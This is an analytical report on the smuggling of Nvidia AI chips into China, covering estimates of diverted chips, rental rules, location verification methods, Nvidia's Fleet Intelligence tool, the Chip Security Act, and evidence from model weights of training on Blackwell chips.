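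C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ownership was also hard to establish. A Chinese gaming company once owned it, and another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, whose own ownership is unclear, bought it in 2023. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, the licence requirement would apply to it even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Checking a buyer's name against a list of banned companies does little to identify an owner who controls the buyer through two or three other companies.

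Megaspeed denies diverting chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and US and Singaporean authorities are investigating. The US government has since put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. Tom's Hardware overstates what investigators know by treating all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's Nvidia imports as chips that reached China. C4ADS gives that figure for imports into Southeast Asia and doesn't claim to have proved where the chips went next.

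### Open resale

Many sellers of restricted chips advertise openly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Among the listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers offered about 1,200 chips on average and those for separate cards about 400. CNAS (2025) calculates that these figures imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock, and two of them may advertise the same server.

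By April 2026, a server with eight B300 chips cost about $1 million in China, nearly twice its earlier price, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The article's industry sources said that a crackdown on smuggling had reduced supply, but they also described strong demand from Chinese technology companies. The increase suggests that enforcement was having an effect, but it doesn't show how large that effect was. The higher price also made each successful smuggled shipment more profitable.

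Some dealers sell beyond China. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026) summarises WireScreen's investigation of Foshan Runli Technology, which advertises on a Russian-language channel of the messaging service Telegram. On 12 October 2026, Runli offered 80 servers with eight B300 chips each. It said the servers were in Malaysia and could be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong. At Chinese prices, the 640 chips would be worth about $80 million. Exporting them to Russia would require a US licence, and the US government has had a policy of refusing such licences since February 2022.

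The evidence for deliveries is much weaker. Trade records show that Runli shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over the past three years, and one customer was an electronics firm that says it supplies the Russian military. But the records don't include the maker of the processors. WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips or find out how the buyers used the equipment. It is also unknown whether the 80 servers exist.

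On the day the November rule took effect, Runli told its followers that having stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal re-export". The route to Russia was already illegal without a licence. Now a sale inside Malaysia needs a licence too, so a supplier can break the law before the server leaves the country. Enforcement will depend heavily on local authorities. Malaysia's trade minister said on 18 November that investigations were under way but that he had not yet seen documentary proof of re-exports. Malaysian data centres will also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could reveal a buyer that uses far too little power to be running all the chips it imported.

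### How many chips have gone to China?

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate for the number of physical chips is lower, at 466,000, because a more powerful chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100.

Epoch calculated the total in two ways. The first starts with chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing:

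estimated total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected

If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, and investigators and journalists detected a quarter of all smuggling, which is about Epoch's central assumption, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%. These results cover nearly the whole range that this method gives, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch chose its central figure partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may or may not be as easy to detect as chip smuggling.

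The total from the list of allegations also depends mostly on two cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents, and neither case has led to a conviction. Epoch allows for this by assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers were diverted, and its lowest assumption for Megaspeed is zero.

The second calculation starts from the market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Typical values within those ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, give 117,000 chips. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, which raises the total to about 143,000. With the full ranges and the data for 2025, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000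 from the first calculation.

The two medians are fairly close, which is encouraging, but the calculations aren't fully independent because they share some cases and draw much of their evidence from the same few newspapers. Epoch averaged random draws from the two calculations, which makes the final range narrower than either one's. If both calculations are wrong in the same direction, that range is too narrow. Epoch also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is a little strong when its own range starts at 290,000.

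### Why the percentages differ so much

Epoch's median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power, implying a world total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. The rows below use the same total to compare narrower definitions of diversion. The first row assumes that the servers sent to China in spring 2025 had the same mix of chips as the rest of Company-1's purchases.

| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
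|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 ($510 million) | about 29,000 | 0.1% |
| Everything Company-1 bought ($2.5 billion) | about 141,000 | 0.6% |
| All the allegations on Epoch's list | about 282,000 | 1.3% |
| Epoch's median, including undetected smuggling | 660,000 | 3% |
| Upper end of Epoch's range | 1.6 million | 7% |

A chip company that counted only the diversion specified in court cases could therefore truthfully put it below half of one percent without contradicting Epoch's estimate. Court cases cover what investigators have found and prosecutors think they can prove, while Epoch tries to estimate all diversion, including shipments that nobody noticed. Weak enforcement can also keep the figure from court cases low, so that figure alone is poor evidence that diversion is rare.

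The percentage of chips diverted also depends on the total used for comparison. A company might divide by its revenue or by the number of chips it sold, and each would give a different result. China's total computing power is the most useful comparison for judging whether export controls limit Chinese AI. Epoch's median estimate of diverted chips is about a third of that total, and the upper end of its range is more than half.

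### Renting chips abroad

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A company in Shanghai can send its training data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there over the internet and download the finished weights. The chips stay where their owner said they were, so a location check would not detect this. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed it, as long as the customer wasn't under sanctions and didn't use the chips for a prohibited purpose.

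The new rule restricts large rentals anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia or about 20 other places. The Vanguard USA cites a calculation that puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, or 94 eight-chip servers. Data centres that share their work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting a large job between two connected buildings. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

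The restriction also applies to chips already in place. According to National Law Review, if a data centre in Thailand bought chips for local customers and later decides to rent a large number to a Chinese company, it needs permission. Operators that already had large Chinese customers when the rule appeared must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, or risk losing access to future exports.

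To enforce this rule, officials need contracts, payment records and evidence of who owns each customer. Intermediaries can obscure the real customer, so the rule also covers companies outside China that rent the chips to train models for Chinese companies. Holland & Knight point out that BIS also claims authority over some rentals under an earlier rule. BIS believes that rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that read it more narrowly should report themselves.

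It is too early to know how much rental the rule will prevent, and the rule could increase smuggling, because a Chinese company that loses its rented chips still needs computing power. Epoch thinks smuggling increased for a similar reason after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia can also leave the country as a file, and the 2025 control on exporting weights no longer exists.

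### What a used server may still contain

A resold server can also carry data from its previous use. GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the server's storage drives keep theirs. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is, and the data stay on the drive until something overwrites them. A buyer with ordinary recovery software may find customers' files, passwords or a model. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up about 140 gigabytes, which easily fits on one drive.

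Reselling a server with a published model still on its drives does little harm, because anyone can already download that model. If the model is private, the buyer gets a complete copy and the developer might never find out. Companies can prevent this by encrypting the drives from the start and destroying the key before a sale, or by erasing the drives and checking that the erasure worked. A data centre that rents out its servers has to do the same with any data its customers leave behind. The serial number on a server's case can identify the machine, but it doesn't show whether anyone erased the drives.

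## How can a chip be located after it is resold?

The simplest way to find out whether a server is still where its buyer said it would be is to go and look. Nobody has time to examine every machine in a large data centre, but a random sample can reveal a lot:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

Here n is the number of servers the inspector checks. Suppose a company bought 1,000 servers and has secretly sold 50 of them. If the inspector checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing server is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The true figure is slightly higher, because the inspector doesn't check any server twice.

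The inspector has to pick those 60 from the seller's shipping records and ask to see each one, because a sample taken from the racks would include only machines that are still there. Nvidia's count of chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for suspected diversion, has the same limitation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". That count is reassuring only if it matches the number of chips Megaspeed imported, and press reports put the difference at about 50,000.

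Small losses are much harder to find. If only 5 of the 1,000 servers are missing, an inspector who checks 60 has about a 26% chance of finding a gap, and would have to check 450 to reach 95%. Sampling therefore works best against large-scale diversion.

### Labels and replicas

The calculation applies only if a missing server leaves a visible gap. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used non-working replicas to deceive auditors. An inspector who only reads labels would accept any replica with the right serial number, and could check all 1,000 servers without noticing anything wrong. If the inspector recognises one replica in ten, the share of servers detectable as missing falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of detecting at least one in 60 checks falls from 95% to 26%.

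It is better to switch the server on and test its chips. Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips contains a secret key for signing messages. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it, and a certificate that leads back to Nvidia confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip. A replica fails this test because it has no such key, and replaying an earlier answer fails because the number is different each time. If the inspector also compares each chip's identity with the shipping records, each of the 60 checks counts in full again.

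Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a bill in the US Congress provides for "periodic" inspections, when they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. An owner who knows the date of an inspection could prepare by borrowing servers from another site, although signed identities would reveal this if an inspector recorded the same chips at both sites.

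Chips also move for innocent reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another company. That could power about 55,000 chips at roughly 1,250 watts each, the figure from the Super Micro case. If the building was nearly full, many chips had to go elsewhere, and an inspection from March would not have shown where they were in May.

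### How signal delay limits distance

A remote check of a chip's location could be repeated every day. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because its signals often can't get through data centre walls and are fairly easy to fake. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes an alternative that measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

The check begins with a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends the result back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and that it could not have prepared the reply in advance. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance:

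maximum distance = ½ × (round-trip time − minimum signing time) × signal speed

The signal travels to the chip and back, so the distance is calculated from half the round-trip time. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within about 1,000 km, even if the chip signs its reply instantly.

Suppose a company says its servers are in Kuala Lumpur, but an examiner suspects they are in Shenzhen. The distances below are approximate straight-line distances.

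| Landmark | Distance to Kuala Lumpur | Fastest possible reply | Distance to Shenzhen | Fastest possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 320 km | 3.2 ms | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,200 km | 12 ms | 1,700 km | 17 ms |
| Hong Kong | 2,500 km | 25 ms | 30 km | 0.3 ms |

If the landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply in 10 ms, the chip is not in Shenzhen, since a reply over fibre from there would take at least 26 ms. Similarly, a reply to Hong Kong in 5 ms would show that the chip is not in Kuala Lumpur. The owner could hide that the chip is near Hong Kong by delaying its reply there, but cannot speed up its reply to Singapore. A company that wants to prove where its chips are therefore needs them to reply quickly to a nearby landmark.

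### Errors and costs

Almost every source of error makes the chip seem too far away. Cables take detours, and network equipment adds delays, especially when it is busy. A reply from Kuala Lumpur might reach Singapore after 8 ms instead of 3.2, which would raise the limit from 320 km to 800. The examiner can reduce this error by sending many challenges and keeping the fastest reply.

If signing takes 100 ms and the examiner subtracts none of it, the distance limit grows by 10,000 km and the check becomes useless. Subtracting too much is worse, because it could make a distant chip appear close. The examiner therefore needs to know the shortest time in which the chip can sign. A very cautious examiner would also allow for radio links, which can carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a 10 ms round trip would mean the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

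Even a good measurement may be too coarse to show which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 ms to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Ordinary network delays could easily exceed that. The examiner would then need to use landmarks in several directions or send an inspector.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the upper figure is roughly the price of a dozen B300 servers in China in April 2026. IAPS research also suggests that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. Five hundred landmarks spread evenly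 over the earth's land would put one within about 350 km of every data centre, and operators could shorten that distance by placing landmarks where the data centres are.

Transformer reports that the method worked in a demonstration with H100 chips. The landmarks were ordinary servers rented from Google, which suggests that nobody has to build a new network. The article doesn't give the accuracy, the number of chips or the distances involved. A demonstration with cooperative owners also can't show how the system would perform against smugglers.

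Smugglers seem to have few ways to defeat the location check. James Petrie, a specialist in computer security at the Future of Life Institute, says that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is stored on the chip itself, where it is very hard to remove. Somebody with highly specialised tools might still defeat the check, but a smuggler with thousands of chips would presumably want a cheaper method. Slowing the chip's replies is cheap, but it widens the range of possible locations so much that it would look suspicious.

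A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected from the landmarks. The check then gives no location, and the examiner has to work out why the chip didn't respond. If 1% of 100,000 honestly owned chips are switched off or under repair on a given day, 1,000 of them won't respond. If smugglers have taken and disconnected another 200, only one in six of the unresponsive chips is smuggled. If the examiner waited a month before raising an alarm, many of the chips under repair would be back online, and an inspector could visit the owners of the rest.

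Delay measurements don't show who owns or rents a chip. For example, an unlicensed sale to a company across the street would hardly change the chip's distance from Singapore.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where chips are. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require the tool "for non-US Neocloud providers", according to the statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips, so the requirement apparently exempts foreign universities and banks that run their own servers, as well as dealers who never plug the chips in.

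When Nvidia described the software in December 2025, installing it was voluntary. Early in November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. The announcement at the end of the month extended the obligation to neoclouds outside the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows when the obligation starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

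The operator of a data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent collects data on power, temperature, use and faults, and sends it to an online service that Nvidia runs. Once a day, or on request, the service can check that a chip is genuine. The agent's code is public, so operators can see what it collects. The agent can't change a server's settings, and Nvidia can't use it to switch off a smuggled chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

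It is less clear how the service determines location. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia developed a method that uses network delays and data from the chips, and PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, says it can indicate the country. But Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes operators themselves grouping machines by data centre, state or country. In later versions, the agent groups them automatically. A location typed in by the operator is unverified, so it is weaker evidence than one Nvidia measures from outside. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said which method it will use in audits.

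Accounts also differ on who sees the data. The operator can view them on a dashboard and show reports to BIS officials. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the tool can't identify smuggled stock by itself and doesn't give data directly to Nvidia. Yet the data are on a service that Nvidia manages. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia stores the data for its customers but doesn't routinely look up where their chips are. If so, the system works only if customers are willing to share the results or BIS can require them to.

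### When a chip stops reporting

The most important feature is how the service handles machines that stop reporting, because a diverted server will probably do so before it reaches China. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the dashboard marks such a machine as offline and records when it last reported. Operators can have offline machines removed automatically after a certain time, but this setting is off by default. The service keeps a list of removed machines, which still appear in inventory reports.

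That is a sensible design for an auditor, who can request the list and ask about each machine on it. The main weakness is that operators can set how long the service keeps its data. The default in the early user guide was 365 days, and an audit two years after a sale might need older data. Nothing in Nvidia's documents suggests that a chip's failure to report triggers a message to BIS.

An auditor can also compare the number of chips a neocloud bought with the number it has enrolled. If a company bought 10,000 chips and has enrolled only 6,000, the auditor can ask about the other 4,000 without any location data. This would catch a buyer who never intended to use the chips, but somebody has to combine Nvidia's sales records with the enrolment data. Nvidia's records may not be enough, because many chips pass through server makers and dealers before they reach the buyer.

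Nvidia's tool still covers only a small share of its chips. Nvidia says more than 100,000 are enrolled, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). A month earlier, an Nvidia spokesperson had said that tens of millions of its GPUs were in service in approved countries. Even if that means only 20 million, the tool covers about 0.5% of them. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than four times the number enrolled.

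Nvidia can pressure companies that want more chips by refusing to supply them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. The threat of withholding chips may be weaker where it is most needed, because Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A neocloud there that doesn't expect more chips has less to lose by not complying.

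### The chips that Lava found

In October 2026 the Israeli security company Lava found restricted chips by looking for owners who had left their monitoring software open to the internet. Many data centres use another Nvidia program, DCGM Exporter, to monitor the health of their GPUs. Its output includes each chip's exact model and a unique identifier. The program is meant for internal use, but some operators let anyone read its output without a password.

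The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs worldwide this way, at just over 2,000 internet addresses. Of these GPUs, 4,724 were at addresses that location databases assign to China. They included 374 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, mostly in groups of eight, as in an ordinary AI server. Thirty-two were B300s, the equivalent of four servers, which would have cost about $4 million at Chinese prices in April.

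News reports placed the B300s on the network of state-owned China Telecom, although Lava's post did not name the company. An internet provider lends its addresses to customers, so a chip on its network could belong to any of them. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* therefore goes further than the evidence when it treats the chips as being in China Telecom's own server racks.

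Lava could not confirm that the chips were in China. An internet address shows where traffic joins the network, and a company can route traffic through China from servers elsewhere. Lava warned about this and said that its finding didn't establish any violation of export controls. The readings were also unsigned, so they were reliable only if the monitoring software reported accurately.

Delay measurements might have helped. A quick reply to a landmark server in China would show that something nearby had answered, though perhaps only a computer relaying messages. If the chip itself had signed a fresh random number within a few milliseconds, there would be little doubt that it was nearby, but DCGM Exporter wasn't built to provide such a reply.

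Nvidia did not deny the finding. Its spokesperson said that diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent and called smuggling "a nonfactor". The 32 chips neither support nor refute this, because Lava could see only the equipment of careless operators and would have missed any smuggler who put a password on the monitoring page. The search is still worth repeating, since it costs little and doesn't require the owner's cooperation. The unique identifiers could also be very useful to Nvidia if it can match them with its sales records.

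### Trackers in the box

A shipment tracker is a small battery-powered device that reports its position while goods are in transit. It could show that a crate addressed to Bangkok went on to Hong Kong. None of the methods above can do this, because they need a working server. But a tracker only locates what it is attached to, so one in the original packaging would have been left behind when the Super Micro servers were allegedly moved into unmarked boxes.

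Putting the tracker inside the server would solve that problem, but the customer might reasonably object to a hidden radio in a computer that holds confidential data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia has said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. A declared tracker would be easier to defend but also easier to remove. In either case the battery runs out, so trackers are mostly useful for journeys of a few weeks.

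### Serial numbers

A serial number can reveal a resale long after the chip was shipped. In November 2026 it emerged that Shanghai Shuoyao, a company, had used a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as security for a $14 million loan. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* explains that the company put the rack's serial number on its loan application, the lender filed the application with Chinese regulators, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. Bloomberg found a second Blackwell system in the same Shanghai data centre through another loan.

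After the Bloomberg report, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* notes that Gigabyte did not name the customer. Investigators learned where the servers were first shipped and where they ended up, but not the route they took or who arranged it.

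Gigabyte could identify the first buyer from its own shipping records. A shared register would also record each later sale, as a vehicle register does. The seller would enter the buyer's name, and a buyer could check before paying that the seller was the last registered owner. If a server then appeared in Shanghai, the register would show its last registered owner, who would have to explain what happened next.

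Such a register would work only if honest dealers had a reason to use it. If the registered owner remained responsible for a missing server, a dealer who sold it legally would want the sale on record. A smuggler wouldn't register a sale to China, but would still be listed as the owner of servers that an inspector could ask to see. The register would also need good security, because how much computing power each owner has is commercially sensitive.

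Serial numbers need to be reliable. Nvidia's release notes mention an error, since corrected, that made Fleet Intelligence show duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, a Blackwell product. An auditor who didn't know about the error might have suspected a forgery or counted two chips as one. Labels are even easier to get wrong, deliberately or not, so a register should record both the number on the case and the identity that the chip can prove with its key.

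### Is a second-hand chip genuine?

A buyer of a used server can use the same key. For Fleet Intelligence, the agent requests measurements of the chip's built-in software and settings. The chip signs the measurements, and the agent sends them to Nvidia's verification service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it made that software. The service returns a pass or a fail.

A pass shows that the chip came from Nvidia and that nobody has tampered with the software the check covers. A relabelled older chip or an empty case would fail. The buyer should run the test or watch it being run, because a seller could present an old result from a different machine. Fleet Intelligence can also produce an inventory report with a digital signature from Nvidia, so that any later edits would be detectable.

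The test doesn't show whether the seller owns the chip or may legally sell it. A smuggled B300 is still genuine, so it should pass. The test also can't measure wear, but Fleet Intelligence's records of past faults and temperatures might help if the seller shares them.

Fleet Intelligence offers this test only for Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. This leaves out the H100 and H200, which probably make up much of the second-hand market. The location trial showed that the H100 can prove its identity, so the limitation seems to be in the service, not the chip.

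### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make some kind of check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version a few days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that version in March 2026. It would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

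The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By 4 December 2026, it was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

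The committee's version joins several acceptable mechanisms with "or", which leaves the choice to the department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three: inspections, written statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Some of these are much stronger than others. A written statement would hardly have stopped the Super Micro defendants, who allegedly used false leases. They would have found it much harder to produce signed replies to a trusted landmark.

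Supporters mainly argue that a check would deter smugglers at low cost. BIS has few staff and no reliable way to know where chips go after export. With a daily check, it could pick out the ten buyers to visit from among thousands. Smuggling is also much riskier for a buyer who expects a visit within weeks after the servers stop responding. The deterrent depends on those visits, though, and AI Frontiers warns that BIS may struggle to act on failed checks without more money.

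The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is weaker now. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, but less than three weeks later it made its own location tool compulsory for some customers. "Untested" is still partly fair, because no one has published a trial on thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat.

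A related complaint is that a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years, but location checks on recent chips would probably need only new software. IAPS thinks a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. The committee's version of the act allows up to a year after it becomes law, which Rehman considers too slow.

Opponents also fear that a compulsory check would create security weaknesses. They compare it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for a chip that would have given officials access to encrypted communications. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The bill doesn't require a kill switch, and a chip can sign a random number without revealing anything about its owner's work.

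Still, any program that answers messages from outside can have faults. DCGM Exporter, the software behind Lava's discovery, had a serious one, which Nvidia has fixed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates it 8.2 out of 10 and says it could let an attacker disrupt the service and obtain information. The compulsory part should therefore be as small as possible. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a location check needs, including how hard each chip is working, and a customer could reasonably accept the check but refuse the rest.

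The possible loss of foreign trust is a harder objection to answer. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and buyers elsewhere may not want American officials to know where their computers are. If enough of them turn to Huawei, the United States loses the sales and the ability to check where the chips are. But Huawei's chips are still well behind in quality and supply, and location checks could persuade the US government to approve sales to countries it would otherwise refuse. Some governments also want more information about chip sales. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports.

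Spoofing is a good reason not to rely on satellite positions, internet addresses or locations that owners enter themselves. It is less of a concern for signed replies with a time limit, because a distant chip can't send them early. AI Frontiers mentions a stronger measure, chips that slow down or stop working outside an approved area, but says that making this secure may require more extensive changes. This measure would also be very close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes, and a mistaken location could shut down an honest customer's data centre. An occasional error matters less when a check only reports a location, because an inspector can go and look.

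## What do published weights reveal about the chips behind them?

A location check can find a chip only if its owner connects it or leaves it exposed. Published weights may give investigators another clue when a company has used restricted chips to make a model. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, reported that six models from four Chinese companies contain number patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He published the analysis through Unemployment Labs, a research group he launched after leaving OpenAI, according to Claburn's *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*.

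### How a chip arranges the starting values

PyTorch calculates a model's random starting weights from a seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same numbers. On GPUs it uses a generator called Philox, as *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) confirms. A large model needs billions of starting values, so the GPU divides the work among threads that run at the same time.

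Each worker produces its own sequence and writes the numbers at regular intervals. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example. If 48 workers share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If there are 40, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. In general:

position of a worker's kth number = worker's place in the queue + (k − 1) × number of workers

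Position 49 holds the first worker's second number if there were 48 workers, and the ninth worker's second number if there were 40. Anyone who knows the seed can calculate both numbers and check which one is in the model. The first 40 positions are the same either way, so a table of weights has to be longer than that to show which number of workers was used.

Real GPUs have far more workers, and the number depends on how many streaming multiprocessors, or processing units, the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the counts for Blackwell and for Hopper, the previous generation. For large tables, each unit runs 2,048 threads.

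| Chips | Processing units | Workers | First three positions the first worker fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, including the H100 | 132 | 270,336 | 1, 270,337 and 540,673 |
| B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 1, 303,105 and 606,209 |
| GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 1, 311,297 and 622,593 |

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an earlier paper on making training exactly repeatable on different GPUs, reports the same effect. PyTorch's random numbers matched across the GPUs for tables of up to 40,960 values, but at 40,961 an older chip's numbers began to differ from the others. This independently supports the mechanism, although the paper doesn't cover identifying a chip from a finished model.

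Chips with the same number of units leave the same pattern, so the method can't distinguish a B200 from a B300. That hardly matters for export controls, which treat all Blackwell chips alike, but it matters more for Hopper chips. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* notes that the H800, H100 and H200 share one pattern. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market when the H100 already needed a licence, so a Hopper pattern reveals little about whether a sale was legal.

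### Why some starting values survive

These patterns can survive training, even though training repeatedly adjusts the weights. A language model uses a token's row of numbers only when that token appears, and developers often reserve tokens that never appear in the training text. Training can leave the rows for those tokens exactly as the GPU first wrote them. Other weights change but keep a weak statistical resemblance to their starting values.

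DePue did not know which seeds the companies had used. He searched roughly six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for any that reproduced the published weights, then tested the best combinations on weights he had kept out of the search.

That second step is important because such a long search will produce some strong matches by chance. If accidental matches follow a normal distribution, a match of at least 7 standard deviations occurs about once in 800 billion attempts, so six trillion attempts should produce seven or eight. DePue's own statistical model put the strongest accidental match near 8 standard deviations. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. Nobody can check a statistical model at such extreme values, so the exact figures mean little, but even the weakest of these matches is about six times as strong as the strongest accidental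 match he expected.

### Tests on real chips

The most convincing evidence comes from running ordinary PyTorch on the chips themselves. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report, says that DePue's team chose 469 rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and that a B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit, while an H100 reproduced none. The B300's versions of another 16 rows closely resembled the published ones, and training had partly changed the remaining 8.

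For the older DeepSeek-V3, the result was reversed. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, and the B300 failed. DePue found the same seed in both models, and changing that seed by one eliminated the matches. A company might well reuse a seed across models, but two unrelated false matches would be very unlikely to share one.

DePue also rented a GB200 and tested the 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and he reports that all 13 matched. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a very high correlation, which may be weaker than the exact matches for V4-Flash.

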